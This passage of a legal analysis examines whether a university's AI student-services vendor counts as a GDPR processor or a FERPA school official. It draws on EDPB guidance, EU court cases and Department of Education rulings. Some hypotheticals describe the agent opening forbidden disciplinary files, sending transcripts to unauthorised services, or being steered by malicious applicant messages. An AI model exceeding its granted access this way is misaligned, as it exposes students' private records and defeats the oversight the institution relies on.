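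The guidelines give an example close to the university's situation, in which a company outsources customer service to a call centre that uses its own software and equipment to handle the company's customer data. The call centre is a processor because it uses the data only for the company's purposes and on the company's instructions, even though the company never told it which software to run. The same reasoning applies if a language model replaces the call centre's staff.

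An accounting firm that audits a client's books, and decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep them, is a controller. A law firm that represents a client in a dispute is usually a controller too, because it decides what information to use and how. Under US agency law, by contrast, the lawyer is the client's legal agent. A vendor whose service selects the relevant records itself could therefore be a legal agent under the *Restatement* and, if it resembled the law firm closely enough, a controller under the GDPR.

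The university cannot avoid being a controller by never looking at the conversations. In another example from the guidelines, a company commissions market research and sees only the statistics. It is still the controller, because it asked for the research and specified what information to collect.

### Standard products and weak customers

Many vendors call themselves processors in their standard terms. The EDPB treats this label only as evidence. A company that in fact decides why and how to process the data is a controller, whatever the contract calls it. The parties cannot negotiate the roles, because they could then assign legal responsibility to whichever of them they liked.

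A vendor may offer the same service to everyone on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and remain a processor. But the customer must receive a detailed description of the service, actively approve the way the vendor will process the data, and ask for any changes it needs. The vendor may not later change an essential element without the customer's approval. To change its data-processing terms, the vendor must notify the customer directly and get its agreement. Posting the new terms on a website does not comply with Article 28.

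Under the GDPR, choosing a product for its own purpose makes a customer a controller, with all of a controller's duties, even if its only decision is whether to buy. A Priceline customer had about as much say, and a US court held that this was too little to create an agency relationship.

A small college has these duties even if it lacks the power to carry them out. According to the EDPB, weak bargaining power does not justify accepting unlawful terms, and a customer that freely accepts a vendor's terms takes full responsibility for complying with the GDPR. The guidelines suggest that official standard contractual clauses can redress some of the imbalance. Otherwise, the college can only refuse the product, and it has the most leverage before it moves its admissions office onto the vendor's system.

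### Instructions, sub-processors and audits

The controller has to document its instructions. An email is enough, though the EDPB recommends keeping all instructions with the contract and adding a template for new ones. Instructions can cover permitted and forbidden uses of the data, detailed procedures and security. The vendor can propose an instruction, which takes effect once the university accepts it. If the vendor thinks an instruction breaks data-protection law, it must tell the university immediately.

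The agent's standing instructions are a written record, and the university can save every version, but they are directions for the model, while Article 29 binds the vendor. Suppose the university writes "never open disciplinary files" only in the standing instructions. If the model opens one anyway, the vendor can say that it ran the software exactly as configured. The university should therefore also put the sentence in an annex to the contract, to instruct the vendor to make sure the agent doesn't open those files.

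If the company that supplies the vendor's language model handles applicants' data to produce the answers, it is normally a sub-processor, and the vendor needs the university's written authorisation before using it. A specific authorisation covers one named company for one task, and if the university does not reply to a request in time, the request counts as refused. With a general authorisation, the vendor must notify the university of each planned change and may go ahead if the university does not object in time. Updating a web page from time to time is not sufficient notice, because the vendor has to point out each new company. The vendor must also impose on the sub-processor the same obligations it owes the university, and it is liable to the university for the sub-processor's failures.

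In Opinion 22/2024, the EDPB added that a controller should keep readily available, at all times and however low the risk, the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor. The university would therefore also need these details for the cloud company that hosts the model.

These rules affect the vendor's emergency plans. A vendor that switched to another company's model during the suspension of Claude Fable 5 would have sent applicants' data to a new sub-processor, with no time to wait for objections. The university can avoid this problem by authorising the standby company at the start.

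Finally, the vendor must allow audits and contribute to them. The vendor may suggest an auditor, but the university makes the choice, and the EDPB warns against fees high enough to deter audits. The vendor must also explain how its systems work, where the data are, how long it keeps them and who has access. After signing the contract, the university must check at suitable intervals that the vendor's guarantees still hold.

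This kind of audit can establish which records the agent opened and whether the vendor deleted old conversations on time. It will be much less useful for finding out why the model opened a particular record, and the vendor may not know either.

### An agent that chooses its own steps

The type of data is an essential element, so the controller has to decide it. But an AI agent may decide for itself mid-task that it needs to see an applicant's medical note, and we then need to know whose decision that was.

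In January 2026 the ICO published a report on agentic AI. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the report states explicitly that it is not guidance, but one of the novel risks it lists is the difficulty of working out who is a controller and who is a processor along the supply chain. The Spanish authority published much fuller guidelines on 18 February. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls it the first European authority to issue such elaborate guidance on agents.

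The Spanish answer is that the software carries out the processing but responsibility stays with an organisation. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* summarises this as a distinction between execution and responsibility. The AEPD suggests imagining the same task without an agent, working out what role each company would have, and then adding any extra processing that the agent's own components cause. Applied to the university, its approach gives these results:

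| What happens | Role of the outside company |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up an exam board's opening hours without identifying the applicant | None under the GDPR |
| The agent sends a transcript to a translation service | Processor |
| The agent asks an exam board to confirm an applicant's results | Separate controller |
| The vendor supplies the whole agent as a service and handles applicants' data through it | Processor |

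The translation service is the troublesome one, because a clerk would use whichever service the university had already approved, while an agent with free access to the web could pick one itself and send personal data to a company that nobody had authorised or signed a contract with. The AEPD warns that an agent could also give consents or enter into contracts on a user's behalf. It expects a controller that runs its own agent to configure which services the agent can reach and to review their terms. If another company supplies the agent, the controller has the same obligations and must also check the chain of sub-processors.

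Even an agent with a fixed list of services is hard to describe in advance. The AEPD says a different token or a short delay in another system's reply can change the agent's whole plan. The regulator attributes this to poor control over things like sources, versions and memory, rather than to something inherent in agents. It still concludes that testing beforehand becomes fragile, because the same input can lead to very different actions over time. The university's tests in August covered only some of the paths the agent might take.

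I do not think this stops the university from deciding the essential means. Under the guidelines, these include the types of data and the categories of people, which the university can fix without predicting each step. If it gives the agent a credential for application forms and exam results only, it has decided which data the agent may use. The agent's choice of which form to open first then matters no more than a call-centre worker's choice of screen.

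The argument gets weaker as the limits get wider. If the university connects every database it has and tells the agent to "help applicants", it has formally authorised whatever the agent does, while deciding very little of it. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will define their purposes broadly enough to cover whatever an agent might do, and says they should not give an agent information just because it might be useful later. It also accepts that neither developers nor deployers fully control how these systems behave, but says they do control whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate.

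The Spanish guidelines also contain a "rule of 2", which the university's agent would fail. Under this rule, an agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision: take in text from unchecked sources, access sensitive information, and act automatically. The university's agent reads whatever applicants type or attach, opens their records and sends email. The AEPD says that nobody should allow such a configuration, although it calls the rule a general minimum focused on cybersecurity and only a starting point for analysis.

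Staff cannot approve every email, but a credential limited to the logged-in applicant's own record would stop a malicious message from exposing anyone else's. It is debatable whether that satisfies the rule, since the applicant's own health details are still sensitive.

According to the EDPB, an employee who takes customer data to start her own business becomes a controller for that use. Her employer may keep some responsibility if its security was poor. Software cannot become a controller in that way, so if the agent does something with the data that nobody wanted, the processing must be attributed to the university, the vendor or both.

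### When the vendor becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts deciding purposes and means for itself becomes a controller for that processing. It has also broken the rules by going beyond its instructions. In the guidelines' example, a marketing firm receives a client's customer database to advertise the client's products, then also uses it to develop its own business. That extra use makes the firm a controller, even though it is named as a processor in the contract.

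Training is the most likely extra use of the data by an AI vendor. The AEPD gives retraining language models as an example of a purpose unrelated to the controller's own, and adds that this could be legitimate. A vendor that trains its general product on applicants' emails would therefore be a controller for the training and need its own legal basis for it, while remaining a processor for answering the applicants.

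If the contract says "the vendor may use the data to improve its services", a vendor that does so has not exceeded the contract, but it is still pursuing a purpose of its own. The clause therefore permits a disclosure to another controller, and the university needs a legal basis for that disclosure and has to tell applicants about it. If the university and the vendor both shaped the training and both wanted the result, they could be joint controllers.

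The EDPB treats a recruiter and an employer as joint controllers in a similar case, where the recruiter combines the employer's CVs with those in its own database to run a matching service. A company is a joint controller only if it has some purpose of its own for the data, beyond being paid for a service. So a vendor that tuned a separate model on the university's past answers, used it only for the university and deleted it at the end of the contract could probably stay a processor.

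Regulators have become stricter about training. On 4 December 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) disclosed that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could reach. The DPC, which leads the EU's supervision of these companies, told them this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The statement concerns the companies' own plans for email and messaging accounts that people connect to an agent. It does not discuss processors, and an admissions enquiry is less private than a whole inbox. Still, applicants' emails can mention parents, teachers and doctors who do not know that an AI agent will read them, and the DPC raised the same concern about people who write to someone with a connected agent.

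The EDPB has not settled the question for training in general. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it put out for consultation in July, say only that the roles of the organisations that collect training data need a case-by-case analysis. The EDPB may issue more guidance. law.co.il's *EDPB Adopts 2026–2027 Work Program* (2026) reports plans for guidelines on generative AI and on how the EU's AI Act fits with the GDPR.

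Safety monitoring is harder to classify than training. Suppose the model company keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, as Anthropic does with its Fable-class models. If the university knowingly approved this retention as part of the service, the model company can argue that it is a sub-processor carrying out a security measure. But the company chose the period itself, applies it to every customer and is partly protecting its own product, which suggests a separate purpose. A regulator could reasonably decide either way. The AEPD lists security next to retraining as a possible unrelated purpose, and elsewhere says that legitimate interest can justify cybersecurity processing if it is necessary and proportionate.

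The case is much clearer when a vendor uses applicants' financial details to steer them towards a lender that pays it a commission. The vendor would be a controller for that use, and would struggle to find a legal basis for a use it had hidden.

### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

Customers often say they cannot control a standard product from a large supplier. The European Commission, an unusually powerful customer, put that claim to the test with its use of Microsoft 365. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces the rules in this case because EU institutions have their own data-protection regulation, whose processor rules closely follow the GDPR's.

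In 2020 the EDPS reported that the EU institutions' licence with Microsoft let Microsoft define and change how it processed their data. The EDPS considered this a broad right to act as a controller. In May 2021 it opened an investigation into the Commission's use of Microsoft 365.

In March 2024, the EDPS found that the Commission had not specified clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes, and had not ensured proper protection for data that left the European Economic Area. It ordered the Commission to stop, by 9 December 2024, the flow of data to Microsoft and its sub-processors in countries without an EU finding of adequate protection, and to bring the rest of the processing into compliance. The infringements were the Commission's because, as the customer, it had failed to give precise instructions.

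The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, but the Commission also revised its contract with Microsoft. The EDPS closed the case in July 2025 after finding that the Commission now complied. The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes of processing, and required Microsoft and its sub-processors to act on the Commission's documented instructions. It had also limited transfers abroad and tightened the rules on when Microsoft could disclose data.

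So a customer can control a standard product, at least on paper and with enough effort. That took the Commission more than four years from the start of the investigation, and it had a regulator's order to show Microsoft. A single university has neither the Commission's budget nor its importance as a customer. But much of what the EDPS found missing was a precise list of data, purposes and recipients. The university can write such a list before it signs and ask the vendor to accept it.

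### When the controller answers for its processor

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided how far a controller is responsible for what its processor does. In Case C-683/21, Lithuania's National Public Health Centre had asked a company early in the Covid pandemic to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to the virus. The company released the app, but the centre never completed the purchase because it lacked the money. The Lithuanian regulator fined both the centre and the company.

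The centre argued that it had not bought the app or processed any data. The Court held that it could still be a controller if it had helped to decide the purposes and means of processing, unless it had expressly objected before the app became available to the public. A university that lets a vendor run a free trial on real applicants while the contract is still in draft should not assume that the vendor alone is responsible.

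The Court also held that a regulator can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf. There are three exceptions:

- the processor acted for its own purposes;
- it processed the data in a way that was incompatible with the arrangements the controller had made;
- it acted in a way to which the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed.

Like the frolic rule in employer liability, the first exception can relieve the party in charge of responsibility when the other party acts for its own purposes.

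The two rules differ in three ways, though. A business usually avoids vicarious liability if it hires an independent contractor, but a controller can be fined for what a fully independent processor does. An employer can be liable without any fault, whereas the Court allowed fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. Precise instructions also protect a controller more than an employer. An employer is often liable when a clerk uses a forbidden method to do an authorised job, but a controller that laid down clear arrangements can cite the processor's departure from them.

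If the agent emails one applicant's exam results to another while answering a question, the university probably cannot use any of the exceptions, because the agent was doing the university's work with the university's credential. If the vendor secretly copies the results to train its models, the university has a good defence. It would lose much of that defence if the training was disclosed in the vendor's terms and the university signed them without reading them.

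#### Compensation under Article 82

Because fines go to the state, an applicant who wants compensation has to claim it under Article 82, which covers distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court held that applicants must prove actual damage, not just an infringement, but that the damage does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness.

A person harmed by unlawful processing can claim compensation from a controller involved in it, but from the processor only if the processor broke a GDPR duty placed on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, each is liable to that person for all of it, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

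That is hard to prove, as a German lawyer's claim against the legal publisher juris showed in 2024. The company kept sending him advertising after he objected, and it blamed someone who had not followed its instructions. The Court held that a controller cannot escape liability just by showing that a person acting under its authority disobeyed. The same reasoning could easily extend from people to software that the controller chose to deploy. If the agent followed its privacy instructions in 99% of requests, it would still break them about ten times a month with EU applicants alone, and the university could not defend itself against each claim just by showing that it had given the instruction.

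The university could then try to recover money from the vendor. If the annex to the contract included an instruction to the vendor to keep applicants' records separate, and the service mixed them up, the university could argue that the vendor acted against a lawful instruction. The vendor would have a stronger defence if the only instruction was a line of text addressed to the model.

### Two US comparisons

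US privacy law has no single equivalent of the processor test. HIPAA, the health-privacy law, and California's consumer-privacy act each have a rule that deals with the same problem, but neither is likely to apply to the university's agent. HIPAA generally excludes student records that FERPA covers, and the California act applies to for-profit businesses, while most private universities are nonprofits.

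Under HIPAA, a hospital can face penalties for what an outside company does with patient records if the company is its agent under the federal common law of agency. When the US Department of Health and Human Services issued new rules in 2013, it said the essential factor is the hospital's right to control the company's conduct during the work, especially the authority to give interim instructions. If the hospital can control the company only by amending the contract or suing for breach, the company is generally not its agent. The department also thought a company hired to strip identifying details from a small provider's records would probably not be an agent, because the provider would not know enough to direct the work.

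This gives a hospital a reason to avoid controlling the vendor closely. A university that can rewrite its agent's instructions at any time would probably have too much control, and would be liable for what the vendor does. Under the GDPR, giving up that power would not help, because the university would still be the controller and would have less evidence that it had made proper arrangements.

California does more to discourage businesses from leaving their service providers unsupervised. A business there can defend itself against a claim over its provider's misuse of data by showing that it had no reason to expect the misuse. Under the state's regulations, it might lose that defence if it never enforces its contract and never uses its right to audit or test the provider's systems. Agency law, by contrast, treats a right of control as control even if it is never used.

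### The result on launch day

In this hypothetical, the contract bars the vendor from training on applicants' data and names the model company as a sub-processor. The university has read a description of the service and approved it, and the agent's credential still gives it access to every applicant's record.

| Check | Facts on launch day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The university decided to have an agent answer applicants, and the vendor may not use their data for anything else | Met |
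| Which data, and whose | The university chose the records, but the agent can open far more of them than it needs | Met, though the university is probably breaking the rule against using more data than necessary |
| How long | The vendor deletes conversations on the university's schedule; the model company keeps them for 30 days | Unclear for the 30 days |
| Who sees them | The vendor and the model company, both with written approval | Met, if no other company is involved |
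| Instructions | In an annex to the contract, and repeated in the agent's standing instructions | Met |
| Audit | The contract gives the right, and nobody has used it yet | Met for now |

The vendor is probably a processor when it answers applicants. It has a stronger claim to being a processor than to being the university's employee, because the GDPR lets processors choose their own software and methods. The model company is probably a sub-processor when it generates the answers, and might be a controller for the copies it keeps for safety.

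The university gave the agent a credential that opens every record. In doing so, it decided which data the agent may use, so the credential does not change the vendor's status as a processor. But if the agent sends out the wrong applicant's medical note, the university will have to explain why the agent had access to it.

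## School-official exception: deciding whether a school has direct control of student records

The credential that opens every record is also a problem under FERPA, which requires a school to limit what each contractor can see. Unlike the GDPR, FERPA covers only people who attend or have attended the university, wherever they live. An applicant in Berlin can therefore have GDPR rights from her first email but has no FERPA rights at that university until she enrols.

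Once she is a student, the university normally needs her written consent to disclose personally identifiable information from her education records. Section 99.30 of the FERPA regulations requires the consent to be signed and dated, and to specify the records, the purpose of the disclosure and the recipients (EdLaw, *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*, text as of 1 September 2026). An electronic consent is valid if it authenticates the student and shows her approval.

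The U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page defines disclosure to include permitting access. So the university arguably discloses every record the vendor's credential can open, even if the agent never opens most of them.

The school-official exception is the practical option for an agent that answers questions about fees. If the university instead asked each student for consent at login, that consent would not cover a classmate whose record the agent opened by mistake, and staff would have to help everyone who refused. Schools can also release "directory information", such as names and majors, without individual consent unless a student opts out, but grades and unpaid fees are not directory information.

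### The conditions for a contractor

Under section 99.31(a)(1), the university may treat the vendor as a school official if the vendor meets four conditions:

1. It performs a service for which the university would otherwise use employees.
2. It is under the university's direct control "with respect to the use and maintenance of education records".
3. It uses the information only for the purpose for which the university disclosed it, and does not pass it on without consent or another exception.
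4. It has a "legitimate educational interest" in the records, under criteria that the university sets out in its annual notice to students.

The Department explained the first condition in a Federal Register preamble (2008) when it added contractors to the rule. It wanted to keep the exception from covering any company that wants student data so it can sell a product. For example, a school can't use the exception to give student ID numbers to an insurer that offers students cheaper car insurance, because the school isn't outsourcing any of its work. Much the same applies to a lender that wants to reach students with unpaid fees.

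The school does not need employees who could do the work. Many school districts have never employed a lawyer but can still share records with outside counsel. Likewise, it doesn't matter that nobody at the university could run a language model, because answering students is ordinary university work.

A school official has a legitimate educational interest in a record if they need to review it to do their job, according to Department guidance cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026). The annual notice must define "school official" and "legitimate educational interest". It doesn't have to name the vendor, but if it lists only employees as school officials, it would exclude the vendor, so the university should check the wording before launch.

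### What direct control covers

In 2008, some commenters asked the Department what "direct control" meant and whether a school would have to monitor its contractors' operations. The Department answered that a school must be able to control how the contractor maintains, uses and rediscloses education records. It suggested, for example, that a school require the contractor to keep records in a particular way and make them available to parents on request. It then added the words "with respect to the use and maintenance" of records to the final rule.

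The university therefore has to control the records, but the vendor can run the rest of its business as it likes, including choosing its own engineers and servers. The Department considers the location of the work irrelevant as long as the vendor meets the conditions.

The preamble also says that direct control is not meant to turn an independent contractor into an employee under state or federal law. The university could cite this against a claimant who argued that its FERPA controls made it the vendor's employer. But the Department does not decide who is an employee in a state tort case, and a judge could still look at how closely the university directs the agent's work.

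FERPA doesn't require a written contract. One commenter proposed a rule modelled on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial-privacy law. It would have required schools to choose capable contractors and bind them by contract to protect the records. The Department thought this unworkable, partly because schools would have needed formal contracts with parent volunteers.

A school can usually establish direct control over a software vendor through a contract signed by both sides, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014), which recommends that the contract specify how the school will exercise that control. The law firm Troutman warns that a promise to "comply with FERPA" is not enough. It says the agreement should list the records, the permitted purposes and the vendor's staff who may have access, and should leave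 decisions about disclosure to the school.

Agency law requires a right to give interim instructions, but under FERPA, limits fixed in advance may be enough for direct control if they bind the vendor's handling of the records. A vendor could therefore be a school official without being the university's legal agent.

A contract may not give a school direct control if the vendor cannot carry it out. If a vendor promises to delete a student's conversations on request but its software cannot find them, the university has a good claim for breach of contract but does not control how the vendor maintains those records. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that schools need legal control over what happens to the data, not physical access to the vendor's servers. The Forum is right that physical access is unnecessary, but the university should still ask the vendor to delete a test student's records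 before it relies on the clause.

### Terms that the vendor can change

Many vendors offer standard online terms that a customer accepts with a click. The Department's 2014 guidance allows schools to rely on such terms if they contain the necessary limits on access and use. Because the school must have direct control of the records, the guidance urges caution if the vendor can amend the terms without notice, and recommends that both sides agree to any change.

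AACRAO, the registrars' association, takes a stricter view in *Ask the FERPA Professors* (2026). It advises that a school lacks direct control if the vendor can change the terms at any time without the school's approval. It adds that standard terms often allow analytics, product improvement or sharing with affiliates, and often omit any duty to destroy the data.

AACRAO's view fits the regulation better when the vendor can change what it does with student records. A vendor that may not train on student emails now, but can give itself permission later, controls the use of those emails. A right to change prices or the layout of the website is harmless. Terms that let the vendor change its data practices after 30 days' notice fall in between. The university might keep control if it can reject the change, or leave with its records before the change applies, but the Department has not settled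 the point in the preamble or the 2014 guidance.

Staff can also accept terms that nobody has read. In one of the Department's examples, a teacher signs a whole class up for a photo-sharing app whose terms let the provider use the information to sell merchandise. The district decides that the terms violate FERPA, blocks the app and has to negotiate to get the accounts deleted. A university department that adds a free plug-in to the student-services agent could make the same mistake.

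### What the agent reads

The university must also use "reasonable methods" to ensure that school officials can access only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. It may use technical controls or an administrative policy, but a policy must be effective.

In 2008, a parent complained to the Department that her district's software let every school official open every child's special-education plan. The Department replied that schools must have adequate controls to prevent this. A student-services AI agent that can open every student's file has the same flaw.

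The university might point to a standing instruction telling the agent to open only the file of the student who is asking. That resembles an administrative policy, but the agent may not always follow it. Such a policy would be hard to call effective when the university could instead issue a credential that opens only the logged-in student's record.

The university must also use reasonable methods to authenticate anyone who receives records. An email that reads "I'm Maria, please send my transcript to my new address" should not be enough, even if the agent classifies it as genuine.

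### What the agent remembers and logs

An AI agent both reads and creates records. FERPA defines an education record as information recorded in any form that relates directly to a student and is maintained by the school or a party acting for it.

The Supreme Court considered the word "maintain" in *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), a case about pupils who marked each other's papers and called out the grades. It held that the grades were not education records before the teacher wrote them down. The Court took "maintain" to suggest records kept in a filing cabinet in a records room or in a permanent secure database.

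By that reasoning, text that the agent discards when a conversation ends may not be an education record, but a memory that lasts between sessions probably is. For example, if the agent saves a note that a student is behind on fees because her mother is ill, the note relates to her and the vendor keeps it for the university.

FERPA exempts notes that a person makes as a personal memory aid and shows to nobody except a temporary substitute. A clerk's private notes can qualify, but the agent's memory probably can't, because it is stored on a company's servers, where other people can open it.

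Logs that identify students are probably education records too, if the vendor stores them for the university. A student has the right to inspect her records within 45 days of asking, and to request corrections. At 20,000 conversations a month, the vendor could hold 240,000 after a year, and the university would need to find all of hers. The Department recommends that students send these requests to the school, which then gets the records from the vendor, so the vendor does not have to work out who is entitled to them.

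### Training on student records

The vendor may use identifiable records only for the job it was hired to do, which rules out selling them or using them for targeted advertising. It is less clear when the vendor may use them to improve its products. In the 2014 guidance, the Department says a company that provides a school with email and document software may use student data, even in identifiable form, to improve its delivery of those applications, including by filtering spam and monitoring usage. To create new products, the company may use only data without direct or indirect identifiers.

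On that approach, the vendor could probably use the university's conversations to correct the university's agent. Training a general model that it sells to other customers looks more like creating a new product. An update to a shared model that improves the service for both the university and everybody else is harder to classify. The guidance predates today's language models and does not address such updates, so the university should not let the vendor rely on the word "improve".

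Removing names will not always make the data safe to reuse, because information still identifies a student if a reasonable person in the school community could recognise her from it. An email about a rower who missed an exam after knee surgery might identify her to many people on campus. If the vendor trains a model on that email, nobody can easily retrieve or delete it from the weights, so the university would also lose control over how the vendor maintains it.

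### Passing records to another service

The vendor may pass records to another company on the university's behalf if that disclosure also fits a FERPA exception. The model company would normally have to qualify as a school official too. A commenter asked in 2008 how direct control applies to subcontractors and to "third- or fourth-party" hosts, but the Department did not mention them separately in its reply. On a cautious reading, the university's limits must bind every company that receives the records.

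It is again uncertain whether the university directly controls the model company's 30-day safety copies. The company keeps them to look for misuse, which resembles the usage monitoring that the Department allows, so the purpose may be acceptable. But the university cannot shorten the 30 days, which weakens its claim to control how the company maintains the records. The university could argue that it exercised control by knowingly approving the period.

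The problem is simpler when an agent chooses an outside translation service on its own and sends it a transcript, because the university never authorised the disclosure. A vendor that receives a subpoena for a student's records generally has to make a reasonable effort to notify the student before handing them over, and Troutman advises it to ask the school for directions first.

### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

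Section 99.31, as in force on 1 September 2026, does not mention AI and was last amended in 2011. The Congressional Research Service said in June 2026 that AI tools "may raise novel issues" for student privacy, but its account of online vendors still relies on Department guidance from 2014 and 2020.

Others have applied the old rule to AI. Venzke (2025), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told a House subcommittee that data used by educational AI must stay under the direct control of schools, not technology providers. *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance* (Langevine, 2026) urged the Department to issue binding guidance for universities.

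The Department has made FERPA findings on other issues. In January 2026 it found that California's education department had violated the law through policies on telling parents about a child's gender identity, and in April it announced similar findings against four Kansas school districts.

Its action most relevant to a university's vendor concerns a study of student voting. More than 1,000 colleges authorised the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that handles enrolment data, to use their records for the study. The Clearinghouse combined these with voting records, removed the identifying details and sent the results to a project at Tufts University for analysis.

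In a letter to university presidents, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) objected that the matching combined directory information with other student data, and doubted that the study met FERPA's separate exception for research. It warned that any institution using the study's 2026 data could be at risk of violating FERPA. Tufts University replied in its *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE* (2026) that the study complies with FERPA by design. The Clearinghouse ended the arrangement in March, according to The College Fix's *Controversial college voting study partnership dissolved over FERPA privacy concerns*.

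The Department objected to the matching even though the Clearinghouse removed the identifying details before it shared the results. This suggests that a university should be wary of a vendor that offers to combine student records with other data and then strip out the names. However, the letter gives only a preliminary view and does not discuss AI or the school-official exception.

### Consequences for the school, the vendor and the student

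The Department enforces FERPA mainly against schools. If it finds that a school's policy or practice caused a violation, it tells the school how to comply and gives it a reasonable time to do so. A school that still does not comply can face a cease-and-desist order or lose federal funding, under eCFR's *How does the Secretary enforce decisions?*. The Justice Department can also sue. One misdirected transcript is probably not a policy or practice, but knowingly leaving the agent with access to every file could be.

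If the Department finds that a vendor improperly redisclosed records, the school they came from must deny that vendor access to such records for at least five years. The same bar applies if the vendor fails to give the required notice of a subpoena. The bar does not stop the vendor from serving other universities. A vendor that broke the rules only by misusing records internally, for example by training on them, might also avoid the bar, because it refers to redisclosure.

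A five-year bar could hurt the university nearly as much as the vendor. If the Department imposed it in October, the university would have to replace its student-services agent in the middle of term.

Students cannot sue under FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a student sued a private university after one of its employees told the state's teacher-certification office about an allegation of sexual misconduct against the student. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly created an individual right that he could enforce through the federal civil-rights statute. A student may still have a claim under state law. A bill in the 119th Congress, the Parental Rights Relief Act, would allow private suits under FERPA, although plaintiffs in federal court would still have to show a concrete injury.

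So most students can only complain to the Department, which has often been slow to act. An Inspector General's audit found a backlog going back decades (Education Week, 2018). One complaint, about an online school that made its 8,000 students waive their FERPA rights, took five years to resolve.

### Whether the exception is too loose

Clarke (2026) describes the exception as the main way education-technology vendors get student records without parental consent, and objects that these companies answer primarily to shareholders. Clarke also criticises the freedom to reuse de-identified data, and points out that FERPA has no clear cybersecurity requirements.

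The Future of Privacy Forum objects to calling the school-official exception a "loophole". It compares a school's vendor to the company that runs a bank's website, which customers treat as the bank. It considers the exception sound if schools implement it properly, but accepts that whether they do is a fair question.

The Forum is right that schools could hardly operate without contractors, and the written limits on reuse are strict. But Clarke's side has the stronger argument about enforcement. FERPA does not require schools to check that a vendor can protect the records, or to log disclosures to school officials, though it does require a log for many other recipients. A student who asks who has seen her file may therefore never learn that an AI vendor opened it. It is quite possible that nobody will check the vendor's work if the university does not.

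### The result on launch day

Suppose the contract's ban on training covers students as well as applicants, and the vendor cannot change its data terms unless the university agrees. The contract also lets the university retrieve and delete records, and the annual notice includes contractors who provide student services.

| Condition | Facts on launch day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work that employees would otherwise do | The agent answers questions that clerks would answer | Met |
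| Direct control of records | The contract limits how the vendor uses and keeps them | Probably met for the vendor; unclear for the model company's 30-day copies |
| Limits on reuse and redisclosure | The contract bans training and names the model company | Met, if the agent sends records nowhere else |
| Annual notice | Contractors appear in the definition of a school official | Met |
| Access only to records the vendor needs | The credential opens every student's file | Probably not met |

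The vendor probably qualifies as a school official for the records it needs to answer each student. The exception does not cover other records, because FERPA bars a school from disclosing a record to a school official who has no legitimate educational interest in it. The university should therefore replace the credential before the first student logs in.

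## Deciding which tests the deployer meets, before and after a vendor update

Suppose the university has replaced that credential, so the agent can open only the logged-in person's record. The university now has to work out which of the four tests it has enough control to meet. It wants to meet the two data rules, but meeting the other two mostly makes it responsible for what the vendor does.

| | Agency law | Employer liability | Data-processor rules | School-official exception |
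|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the university must control | The task, including by instructions given during the work | The manner and means of the work | The purpose and essential means: which data, whose, for how long, who sees them | How the vendor uses and keeps student records |
| Is an unused right enough? | Yes | Yes, if it covers manner and means | No; the university must make these decisions and keep checking the vendor | Probably, if the vendor is able to comply |
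| Contract or fact? | Fact, with the contract as evidence | Fact, with the contract's label as one factor | Fact decides the roles, but the law also requires a written contract | Mostly contract |
| If the university meets it | The vendor can bind the university within its authority, and owes it loyalty | The university answers for the vendor's torts at work | The vendor may handle the data on the university's behalf | The vendor may see records without students' consent |
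| If it does not | The vendor owes only what the contract promises, though the agent's emails may still bind the university | The university usually does not answer for those torts | The vendor is a controller for that use, which needs its own legal basis | The university needs consent or another exception |

The last column is the least certain because it is hard to say how far a school can fall short of good practice before it loses direct control. A Department of Education finding about Agora, an online school, gives some guidance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Department investigated both the forced waiver of FERPA rights and whether Agora had broken the rules of the school-official exception. On the second point, the Department thought the school's handling of student information "could have been more effective" but found no violation, according to THE Journal's *FERPA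 Finding Reminds Schools to Review Terms of Service* (2018). A university could cite this in its defence, though it would be unwise to rely on one finding about an older kind of online service.

### Standard terms and negotiated terms

The launch-day results so far are for a contract the university negotiated. Many deployers accept standard terms instead. Suppose the university's vendor offers terms like OpenAI's, which are public and include a version for schools.

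| Test | Vendor company | Deciding reason | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Met only with negotiated terms | The settings direct the software, but the vendor has not promised to keep them | Not met, because it is not a person |
| Employer liability | Not met | The vendor decides how to build, test and update the service | Not met; on standard terms it would be, if a court treated software as a worker |
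| Data-processor rules | Met on standard terms | The vendor uses the data only to provide the service | No separate role |
| School-official exception | Met only with negotiated terms or a signed student-data agreement | The vendor must not be able to change its use of records alone | No separate role |

The agency law test is the hardest to decide. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets OpenAI update its services periodically. OpenAI has to notify the customer only if an update materially reduces what the services can do, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks such contracts, describes the same time limit.

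A student's lawyer could reply that facts matter more than terms, and that a university that rewrites the agent's instructions every week is directing the service. That argument is respectable, but weaker if the vendor can take the settings away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) contain a recent example. In October, OpenAI stopped affected business customers from creating new custom GPTs. Existing ones become read-only once migrated, and their owners must then give any new instructions through the replacement.

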